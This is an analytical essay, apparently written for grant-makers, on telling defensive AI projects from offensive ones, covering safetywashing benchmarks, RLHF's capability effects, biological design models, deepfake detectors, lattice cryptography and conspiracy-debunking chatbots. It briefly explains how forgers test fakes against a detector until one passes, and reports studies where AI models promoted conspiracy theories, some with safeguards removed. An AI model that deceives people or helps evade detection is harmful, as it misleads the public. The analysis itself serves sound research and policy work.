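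Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. This should leave some time to prepare, but building resilience is organizational change too, so it may be just as slow. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, however, forecasts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and soon exceed the limits that Kapoor and colleagues expect. A funder who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to support measures that take months, such as offline backups, before those that require rebuilding a health system.

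Resilience is neglected, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence about how effective most resilience measures are against harms from AI. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that such measures can reduce vulnerability and improve recovery, and most of the report's examples come from threats that did not involve AI. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while programs that detect AI-generated content are still at an early stage. One of the few concrete successes for AI itself is Google's Big Sleep agent, which reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. This single case involved resisting an attack rather than recovering from one.

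The older evidence probably applies well to air filters and offline backups, which do the same job whether or not an attack involved AI. It is much less useful for judging a new AI tool, but in some cases a trial would be fairly cheap. If a tool helps clinics restore their computers, for example, a funder could give it to 20 clinics chosen at random from 40 volunteers. On an unannounced day, each clinic would switch to a test copy of its records system. The organizers would then disable the copy and compare how many hours each group took to get it working again.

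## What if a beneficial application also advances dangerous capabilities?

A company that wants to repair clinics' software might first have to train a better programming model than anyone has built before. Its repairs could help defenders, reach every clinic and speed up recovery, and the new model could still make AI more dangerous overall. A capability externality is the advance in general or dangerous AI capabilities that a safety or beneficial project causes as a side effect. It can happen in several ways:

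- A method makes models stronger in general. Training that teaches a model to plan a long software repair will probably help it plan other things, including attacks.
- A dataset or tool gives attackers a specific skill. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that building AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may speed up offense too. Besides flaw-finding tools, their examples include systems that help governments analyze vast amounts of data, which could enable surveillance.
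- Other people copy the knowledge. Even if a team releases no code, a report that a technique works tells everyone else where to look.

A successful product can also attract investment and make rivals hurry.

Each of these calls for a different precaution. A developer can limit who uses a tool but can't take back a published idea. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of AI safety research, former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Ngo (2026) mentions someone known as Janus who knew early on that language models do better when they write out their reasoning. Janus apparently didn't publicize this for fear of speeding up AI. The technique became mainstream over a year later anyway, so keeping quiet at most delayed its spread.

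### Measuring safety and capability together

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed judging safety research by its effect on safety relative to general capabilities. Suppose a model scores 50 on a safety test and 70 on a test of general ability. One team raises the safety score to 60 and leaves general ability at 70. Another also raises the safety score to 60 but raises general ability to 80. The two results look the same on the safety test alone, but the second is harder to judge because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents and also do more damage if misused.

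Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to measure both and show that their work improved the balance. Their example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model has seen before. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without making the classifier much more accurate.

They also write, loosely, of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio." Taken literally, a ratio would be a poor guide for a funder, because a project that adds one point of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio and would rank above one that adds thirty points of safety and one of capability.

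Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require more capable models, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. The second reply is risky because a team that advances capabilities can use it to excuse its own work.

A recent project shows how the measurement can miss advances in capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods that reduced ten failures, such as deception, while largely preserving general capability. They checked whether capability fell, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika worry that it might rise. The project also produced the agents, and Ngo argues that making AI better at alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend,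 is very similar to making it better at capabilities research.

### How "Safetywashing" tested the idea

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-step method to test whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not count for more.

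Principal component analysis then reduced the 12 scores to one by finding the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models and ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model.

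Finally, they reversed the safety benchmarks' scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by capabilities score. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. With five models, swapping two neighbors in one of two identical rankings gives 90%.

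| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting human-written prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
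| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing," and grant applicants have an obvious motive to do it. The last row is the most worrying because it means that the more capable models also knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

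Whether better calibration appears to go along with greater capabilities could depend on the metric. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also reflects accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%. For root-mean-square calibration error, which excludes accuracy, the correlation was only 20.1%. Verbal arguments had not predicted such differences well, so Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

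### Later checks

The models in that analysis are now several generations old, but the finding has partly held up. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Refusal was an exception, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and this tradeoff was distinct from general ability. They also found that tests in which an AI grades free-form answers resembled each other more than tests of the same concept did, so some of the correlations in this kind of research may reflect the tests' format.

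Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents, including one that asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's behavior are safe. The correlation between the ability to recognize safe records and general knowledge fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among twenty. An apparent tradeoff between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among eighteen.

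Newer benchmarks give different results on whether more capable models are safer, probably because they test different behavior. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which covers agents doing long computer tasks, safety tended to rise with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's overall quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights in everyday life, compared models from the same developer and found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

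An improvement in safety may be too small to offset the added risk from greater capabilities. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model fails half as often but people use it for work where each failure does four times the damage, the expected damage doubles.

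### Why a high correlation doesn't condemn a project

A correlation between two scores across models doesn't show that a project which raises one will raise the other. Larger hospitals have more doctors and more fire extinguishers, but a hospital doesn't gain doctors by buying extinguishers.

Newer models may be both more capable and safer because their developers have had more time to work on each. A reader raised this possibility in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the "Safetywashing" paper by its authors. One of them agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and may change as developers adopt new safety techniques. If every leading developer removed dangerous biological knowledge from its models, the −87.5% correlation in the table could become positive.

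A successful safety project might even create a high correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability. The same summary describes the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that stronger models are safer by default.

The correlation is more useful for estimating a project's counterfactual effect. If a safety problem has shrunk with each stronger generation of models, it may disappear in the next generation without a grant, and the funder would do more good by spending the money elsewhere. A low correlation suggests that the problem will persist, but a project to solve it could still do harm if the team published a method that makes every model stronger.

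### The dispute over training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers did much of the early work because they wanted AI to do what people intend. The method also helped turn programs that only continued a text into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited this kind of training as a capability externality, because users prefer smarter models.

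Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defends the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers need basic solutions before they can make progress on harder alignment problems. Building RLHF shows where it fails, and more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. In one of these proposals, AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check directly.

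Christiano also thinks that others would soon have developed RLHF, and that ChatGPT would have been about as influential if it had been trained on examples of good conversations instead. He guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT had the effect of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Ngo supports the point about RLHF with an OpenAI experiment. People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained with human feedback to those from a 175-billion-parameter model that had only learned from examples. The comparison may favor the small model, because it was trained to please the same sort of raters. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that RLHF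 made little difference to ChatGPT. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought a real chatbot needed RLHF.

Christiano and Habryka were closer on the size of the effect than their rhetoric suggests. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that range and estimated the increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka suspected this money would speed up AI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, which would imply roughly 3 to 10 weeks. These are guesses, and they leave out harder questions, such as how much ChatGPT intensified the race between companies.

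The argument that RLHF would have been developed anyway is the weakest part of the defense if it is used to discount only the harm. If others would have introduced RLHF a year later, the early work brought a year of alignment benefits and a year of faster commercial progress. A critic in the same discussion concluded that inevitable work must have no effect either way. Christiano rightly replied that doing something sooner matters, but this is also true of the acceleration.

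Ngo adds that the people who would supposedly have done the work anyway were often safety researchers themselves. For instance, DeepMind began its serious push into language models after hiring Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on them at OpenAI. If three teams each proceed because the other two would, each can be right that its own effect is small, even though together they speed up the whole field.

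Christiano also argues that delay can backfire. If people underestimate AI because nobody has made it easy to use, progress may be slower now but more abrupt later. Ngo replies that researchers have used this reasoning to justify speeding up almost every input to AI, and that early progress usually makes later progress faster. The argument needs evidence that another bottleneck will slow later progress, and Ngo doubts that even the supply of computer chips is still such a bottleneck.

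None of this proves that RLHF did more harm than good, and Ngo doesn't claim to know whether faster AI has been bad for the world. Christiano agrees that RLHF research isn't automatically beneficial and that it should address an important failure. A funder could therefore support a project on how models mislead their human raters and decline one that mainly makes a chatbot more pleasant.

### Biological design models

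Biological design models learn patterns from known proteins or genomes and propose new ones. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory, and a mixture of them overcame resistance in three strains of *E. coli*. Doctors badly need new treatments for bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill. Similar models could also help researchers predict which changes in a virus will make existing vaccines and antibodies less effective, or design new ones.

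Misuse is also easiest to imagine for the last of these, because a prediction that warns vaccine makers could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A digital design is still far from a weapon, since making and testing it takes equipment and laboratory skill. These requirements limit the capability gain for a novice more than for a trained group.

One precaution is to withhold sensitive training data, as the developers of Evo 2 did with data on viruses that infect humans. Nielsen expected further training to undo this easily. Black and colleagues tested the safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) and found that training on the withheld kind of data restored some of the model's ability to make predictions about human viruses. The restored ability was modest, so withholding the data still had some value, but it can't be the only protection for a model that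 anyone can download and retrain.

Results for language models are more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text about biological threats before training and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with safeguards added afterward. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Withholding data therefore seems to work better against people who need the model to supply the knowledge than against people who already have it.

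Funders should also consider how leaving out data reduces a model's benefits. A model trained on little data about human viruses is less useful to people developing vaccines against them, though it may be nearly as good at designing treatments for bacterial infections. Developers might offer vetted laboratories a version trained on more of the data. Excluding data makes the most sense when a project's protective work doesn't depend on it.

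### Comparing two projects

A funder can compare projects by estimating how much sooner each one brings its benefits and its harms. Let *P* be the damage that a project's protection prevents in a year, and *C* the damage that its capability gain causes in a year. Let *t*ₚ and *t*꜀ be the number of years by which the project brings each forward. The net effect is:

*P* × *t*ₚ − *C* × *t*꜀

Suppose two teams want to protect clinics from cyberattacks. The first would train a generally stronger programming model to repair software flaws, but another laboratory will release an equally good one three months later. The second would build a tool that checks whether a software update is safe to install on clinics' machines. Nobody else plans to build such a tool for three years. The figures are invented, and damage is measured in arbitrary units.

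| | Stronger programming model | Update-testing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Protection per year | 100 | 20 |
| Harm from capability gain per year | 60 | 2 |
| Years brought forward | 0.25 | 3 |
| Counterfactual protection | 25 | 60 |
| Counterfactual harm | 15 | 6 |
| Net effect | +10 | +54 |

The programming model protects five times as much per year but is the worse choice. With these figures, it would be the better choice only if it were more than about 16 months ahead of the other laboratory. Its team could make it look better by claiming a full year of protection, or 100 units, while dismissing the harm as inevitable. A reviewer should ask the team to use the same counterfactual for the protection and the harm unless it can explain why they differ. For example, the counterfactuals could differ if the team kept its model private and released only the repaired software, which might bring the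 protection forward by three months and the harm by much less.

The harm is usually harder to estimate than the benefit. If the harm is twice the funder's estimate, the programming model's net effect falls to −5, while the testing tool's is still +48. The testing tool would be net harmful only if the actual harm were more than ten times the estimate.

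## Why do so many applications resist a clean label?

The comparison of the two clinic projects estimated protection and harm separately, but in many applications both come from the same feature, so a developer can't remove the harm without losing the protection. Sometimes a label that was right when it was chosen is wrong a year later, and sometimes the right label depends on a political disagreement that measurement can't settle.

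### The same skill serves attackers and defenders

In cybersecurity, most offensive skills have a defensive counterpart that draws on similar knowledge:

| What an attacker does | What a defender does |
|---|---|
| Gathers information about a target | Tracks threats and the organization's own machines |
| Writes malware and other attack tools | Writes and automates security tools |
| Uses tools to carry out the routine steps of an attack | Runs security tools and controls day to day |
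| Stays hidden during and after the attack | Detects intruders and responds to them |
| Gets in through software flaws or by deceiving employees | Removes flaws and bad settings before anyone exploits them |

Penetration testing, which probes a system's defenses by simulating an attack, uses both offensive and defensive skills. An AI that automates it scans a network, identifies likely weaknesses, tries them and records which ones let it in. These steps are the same whether the customer is a school or a gang that extorts schools. The school then uses the results to fix the weaknesses, while the gang uses them to copy files and demand a ransom.

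As in the ten-flaw model, patch lag favors the gang, which needs only one hole that the school hasn't closed yet.

"Automated security assessment" fits both customers, so a more careful description of the tool won't settle the matter. Naming the user helps much more. The seller could make customers prove that they control a network before they can use the tool on it, and a tool with that restriction is defensive when a school's contractor uses it. But the restriction depends on the seller's control over copies, so it can work for a service that runs on the seller's computers, but hardly at all for a program that anyone can download and alter.

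Some rows of the table show less overlap than others. A system that checks login records for signs of an intruder has little direct use for breaking in, but an attacker who can experiment with it can learn what it misses.

### A defense can train its opponent

This problem is acute for detectors of AI-generated pictures, video and voices, because a better public detector can help people make better fakes. A detector examines a file and returns a score, such as a 90% chance that it is fake. Someone developing a generator can train it on those scores by running a batch of fakes through the detector, adjusting the generator so that the next batch scores lower, and repeating. Generative adversarial networks, an older method of making realistic images, use a similar process in which one network makes images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

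Even a forger who can't retrain a generator can keep testing fakes against a detector until one passes. If the detector catches 95% of fakes and each attempt is independent, this takes 20 attempts on average. A detector that catches 99% raises the average to 100, which still costs little when images are nearly free. Either detector is far more useful against a forger who can't test fakes on it first, because that forger has to send one and hope, with a 5% or 1% chance of success.

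Keeping a detector private is the safest arrangement, but it does badly on the favors-the-many criterion because a newsroom can use the detector and a voter who receives a suspicious video can't. A compromise would be to allow everyone ten checks a day. Ten checks would still give a forger a 40% chance of finding a fake that passes the 95% detector, and the forger could open more accounts to get more checks.

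Detectors can also become outdated without anybody attacking them, so a detector might deserve the label "defensive" for only half a year. It learns the traces that existing generators leave, such as odd textures or unnatural pauses, and the next generators may not leave them. A high score on old fakes is weak evidence that a detector will catch next year's, so a funder should ask for results on generators released after the detector was trained, and ask again every few months.

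Some defenses against fakes give forgers much less to learn from. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature to each photograph, and studying signed photographs won't help a forger produce a valid signature as long as the cryptography is secure. But the signature proves only that the camera took the picture, so a forger can still get a valid signature by photographing a fake image on a screen.

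### Reversing the objective

In 2022, researchers showed that an AI drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules would propose them if its users rewarded toxicity instead. The experiment is now a standard example in debates about AI and chemical weapons. The model isn't purely beneficial, even if the usual reply is right that these molecules, like digital virus designs, are still far from being weapons.

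The problem also arises outside chemistry. To avoid a harm automatically, a program needs a way to measure it, and anyone who has that measure can search for high values instead of low ones. For example, a city might use AI to estimate how much each road closure would delay ambulances, so that it can schedule repairs for when the delays would be shortest. A saboteur could use the same estimates to choose which road to block. More accurate estimates would help both the city and the saboteur.

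When a project resists a clean label, a reviewer should judge its parts separately. A city can publish its repair schedule and keep the program that produced it private. A drug company can publish its promising molecules and share its toxicity model only with laboratories it has checked. Restricting the model gives up more benefit than withholding the city's program, because other chemists could use the model to make safer products.

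A reviewer should also ask how much work the reversal takes. Few people will do it if it requires months of retraining by specialists, but with a chatbot it may take only one changed instruction.

### Weakening one system and strengthening another

Encryption that can withstand quantum computers seemed easy to classify as defensive. Four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026 show that research on breaking this encryption is much harder to classify. Unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude model produced the results.

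A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case with hundreds of dimensions. Lattice encryption relies on problems that are easy to state but very hard to solve, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Structured lattices have an algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient but may give attackers something to exploit. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but may be open to fewer attacks.

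One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. If *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. Ignoring constants, this can be compared with exponential growth. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, *n*^(log₂ *n*) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the components larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

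In practice the constants are enormous. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far from practical. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components, not by enlarging them, so the theoretical speedup doesn't directly give an attack on them. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the group as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

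The other three papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The effect of the research therefore depends on which system one asks about:

| System | Effect of the four papers |
|---|---|
| Older encryption that quantum computers threaten | None, so the reasons to replace it remain |
| Structured lattices, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA | No practical attack, but less confidence in the long run |
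| Unstructured lattices | More confidence |

The label also depends on timing. A criminal can do nothing with the new algorithm today, but CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon and doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break. That uncertainty matters little for a message that loses its value in a week, but more for medical records that have to stay private for forty years, since someone can copy the encrypted files now and decrypt them later.

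CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because delay would leave people relying on systems that are much easier for a quantum computer to break. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remained confident in its standards and urged organizations to move faster. CIRG also encouraged combining schemes based on different mathematics. If two schemes each have a 5% chance of failing within thirty years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Two schemes based on structured lattices would give much less protection, because one discovery might break both. As Otto notes, NIST has already chosen a backup standard, HQC, that uses different mathematics.

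### Why disclosure is partly defensive

Publishing an attack seems offensive because it gives adversaries a starting point, but it also tells defenders about a weakness that exists whether or not anyone publishes it. They can't replace a system they don't know is weak. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in encryption should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but most cryptographers would accept this point.

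Failed attacks are informative for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an encryption system has a serious weakness, and an AI search would find it 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to about 4%. After a briefer search that would find the weakness only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. An announcement that a system "resisted attack" therefore means little without an account of how much effort went into the attack. For this reason, CIRG urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much work they put into each.

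Full publication was a reasonable choice for the lattice results because the attack is so far from practical. Anthropic had also shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the American government two weeks earlier. The choice is different when an attack is closer to working and people haven't replaced the vulnerable system. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) told the government about separate weaknesses in encryption now in use, and have withheld their methods. Publishing and withholding can both be defensive, depending on how soon someone could use the attack and how long the replacement will take.

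### When people disagree about who the attacker is

A chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories protects them from falsehood if the theories are false. To a believer, it may look like a machine that somebody in power programmed to change people's minds. Buterin's misinformation filters raised the same difficulty, though they only block claims rather than argue with the people who believe them.

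Such chatbots do change minds. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) builds on experiments from 2024. Each participant names a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explains why. An AI condenses the answer into one statement, and the participant rates their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discuss it with an AI that argues against it, and rate the statement again. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which are very large effects for this field.

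In the 2026 version, Costello, Pennycook and Rand looked for the cause in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. They changed one feature at a time, for example by making the AI's answers shorter or presenting the conversation as a debate. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. Participants apparently responded to reasons, which makes the chatbot look more like a well-informed teacher than a manipulator.

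Knowing what a teacher should say is harder while the facts are still emerging. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran similar conversations within days of two attacks, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants. Discussing their theory with the AI lowered people's belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with discussing something unrelated. It also changed their minds more than reading a list of known facts did.

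Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the AI relied less on evidence and more on advising caution. That advice was sensible, but the researchers had instructed the AI to reduce belief in each participant's theory when investigators could not yet explain the attack. In June 1972, a chatbot with similar instructions might have argued against the idea that the White House was covering up its connection to the Watergate burglary.

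The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a theory. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The instructions allowed the AI to make things up, except in the third row of the table.

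| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

With the ordinary GPT-4o, promoting conspiracies and arguing against them had effects of about the same size, and switching from one to the other took only a different instruction. Participants also couldn't reliably have identified the AI that promoted conspiracies by how the conversation felt. In the first experiment, they rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the AI that argued against conspiracies.

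Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made persuasion favor the truth. The instruction cut the increase in belief from promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and left the decrease from debunking them nearly intact. If the effects simply add up, promoters would then have to reach about 2.4 times as many people as debunkers to cancel out their work, instead of 1.1 times. In Buterin's terms, the instruction turns a symmetric weapon into a partly asymmetric one. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. It usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. This is encouraging for developers who want such a safeguard, but propagandists can choose another model.

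Accuracy doesn't remove the disagreement entirely, because an AI can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in the theory it promoted by 11.5 points. Checking each claim would therefore miss much of the deception.

When a second conversation corrected the falsehoods, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. They were also much less willing to post in favor of a theory after the AI argued against it, while the AI that promoted theories had little effect on what they would post. These results favor debunkers, as long as the debunkers are right about the facts. An automated check classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot that argued against all of them would usually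 be right. It could be wrong much more often in a country whose government decides what counts as a conspiracy theory.

### What to write in place of a label

A reviewer can often repair a label by adding what it leaves out:

| Application | A more useful judgment |
|---|---|
| Automated penetration testing | Defensive when a school's contractor runs it on the school's network |
| Detector of AI-generated media | Defensive for a newsroom that keeps it private, until a retest in six months |
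| Drug-discovery model | Beneficial as a source of published drug candidates; assess the toxicity model separately |
| Research on breaking encryption | Strengthens the case for unstructured lattices now; review the risk to structured ones as the attack improves |

These judgments take more than one word to state, and each can turn out to be wrong. The school's contractor might use the tool on someone else's network, or the detector might fail its retest. A funder can attach conditions to a grant that cover those events.

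Naming the user and the date won't help classify the conspiracy chatbot if its funder and its audience disagree about who is misleading whom. Calling the project "defensive" would only take the funder's side, so it is better to leave it unlabeled and decide what conditions would make it acceptable to people who distrust its makers. For instance, the funder could require that the chatbot tell people beforehand that it will try to change their minds, and that its developers instruct it to inform rather than persuade. Costello and colleagues tested these changes separately and found the chatbot about as effective with either one as without it.

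## How has the law separated defensive from offensive technology?

Unlike a grant condition, which binds only people who want the money, a law binds everyone, including people with a strong interest in disputing what its words mean. Over the past century, diplomats, legislators and judges have used very different criteria to separate defensive from offensive technology, from the weight of a tank to the wording of an advertisement. Hardly any of the resulting rules mention AI, but people writing rules for AI face many of the same choices.

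### Offensive by nature

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 with about sixty countries, tried to sort weapons by their inherent character. On April 22 the delegates endorsed "qualitative disarmament," which meant banning whole classes of weapons or putting them under international control. They asked expert commissions to identify the weapons that were "most specifically offensive," "most efficacious against national defence" or "most threatening to civilians," according to the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932). If the experts had succeeded, countries could have distinguished offensive postures from defensive ones, an ability that Jervis later thought would ease arms races.

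In the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), countries tended to classify weapons in ways that suited them. The United States called submarines offensive, because they were good for secret preparation and sudden attack, but said that aircraft carriers were not. Japan took the opposite view of both. Britain considered submarines a threat to civilians but not specifically offensive, while France, Poland and four other countries considered them mainly defensive and indispensable to some navies. China and Italy thought submarines were defensive as long as other countries had battleships, but would become offensive if the battleships disappeared.

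Delegates disagreed just as much about tanks. Britain proposed to count those over 25 tons as offensive. France proposed a threshold of about 70 tons, arguing that nothing lighter could attack a permanent fortress, and many other countries wanted to include every tank. Gibson, the acting chairman of the American delegation, telegraphed Washington in May that politics had kept the technical experts from even defining a tank. The countries defeated in the First World War wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties barred them from having, France wanted no limits on mechanized warfare, and Poland and Bulgaria feared losing their defenses against a Soviet attack. In the debate about ships, Time reported, a French delegate called Germany's "pocket battleship" definitely offensive, a German replied by bringing up the wartime blockade of German ports, and the two were soon arguing about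 the Franco-Prussian War and Napoleon.

Both self-interest and the difficulty of classifying weapons were obstacles. The commission on land weapons agreed unanimously that all artillery could serve both attack and defense, and that bigger guns with a longer range had more offensive capacity. But its members disagreed on the cutoff for offensive guns, putting it at about 100, 155 or 220 millimeters, and some argued that it should be lower where the defender was weaker. A 150-millimeter gun that can do little to a concrete fortress can still destroy a trench. Defenders also need tanks and guns to recapture territory that an invader has taken.

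Even a correct classification might not have stayed correct. The experts found that a country with the right mounts in storage could turn fixed fortress guns into mobile ones within hours, and that many countries had vehicles they could quickly convert into tanks or armored cars. Poland therefore wanted any limit on tanks to come with measures against converting farm tractors into tanks or building tanks in tractor factories. Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, and the talks ended without a treaty.

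The delegates made more progress when they also considered where and how a weapon would be used. The commission on naval weapons agreed that mines outside a coastal zone were very dangerous to civilians, while several delegations considered mines near a country's own coast defensive. The committee on chemical weapons concluded that chemicals are weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them." It declined to list forbidden substances because chemists would discover new ones. Instead, it proposed banning the use of any harmful substance to injure an enemy.

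Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and have run into similar difficulties. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) describe a former British definition so strict that Britain could deny having such weapons or intending to develop them. The usual definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, which includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. Lundgren and Wood recommend a neutral basic definition to which people can add details such as the target and the use. Negotiators could then at least agree on what they are discussing before they argue about whether to ban it.

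### Purpose and quantity

Later treaties took up the chemical committee's idea through the general purpose criterion, which bans biological or chemical agents based on their intended purpose and quantity rather than by a fixed list. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop or keep agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." A prophylactic purpose is the prevention of disease, for example by vaccination.

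The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as protection against chemical weapons. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes," according to the definitions published by OPCW, the organization that carries out the treaty. A laboratory can therefore keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a government with a hundred tons of it would struggle to give a peaceful explanation. NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the quantity test guards against abuse of the intent test. The treaty also lists chemicals for inspectors to check, but the ban is not limited to those chemicals, so it covers a new poison as soon as someone invents it.

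Defining a weapon by its purpose is probably the best legal way to separate defense from offense. It lets defenders handle what they are defending against, and a weapons maker can't avoid it by altering a molecule. However, nobody can observe a purpose directly. The chairman of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the biological treaty pointed out that the same microbe and equipment can make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that assessing compliance often means judging intent.

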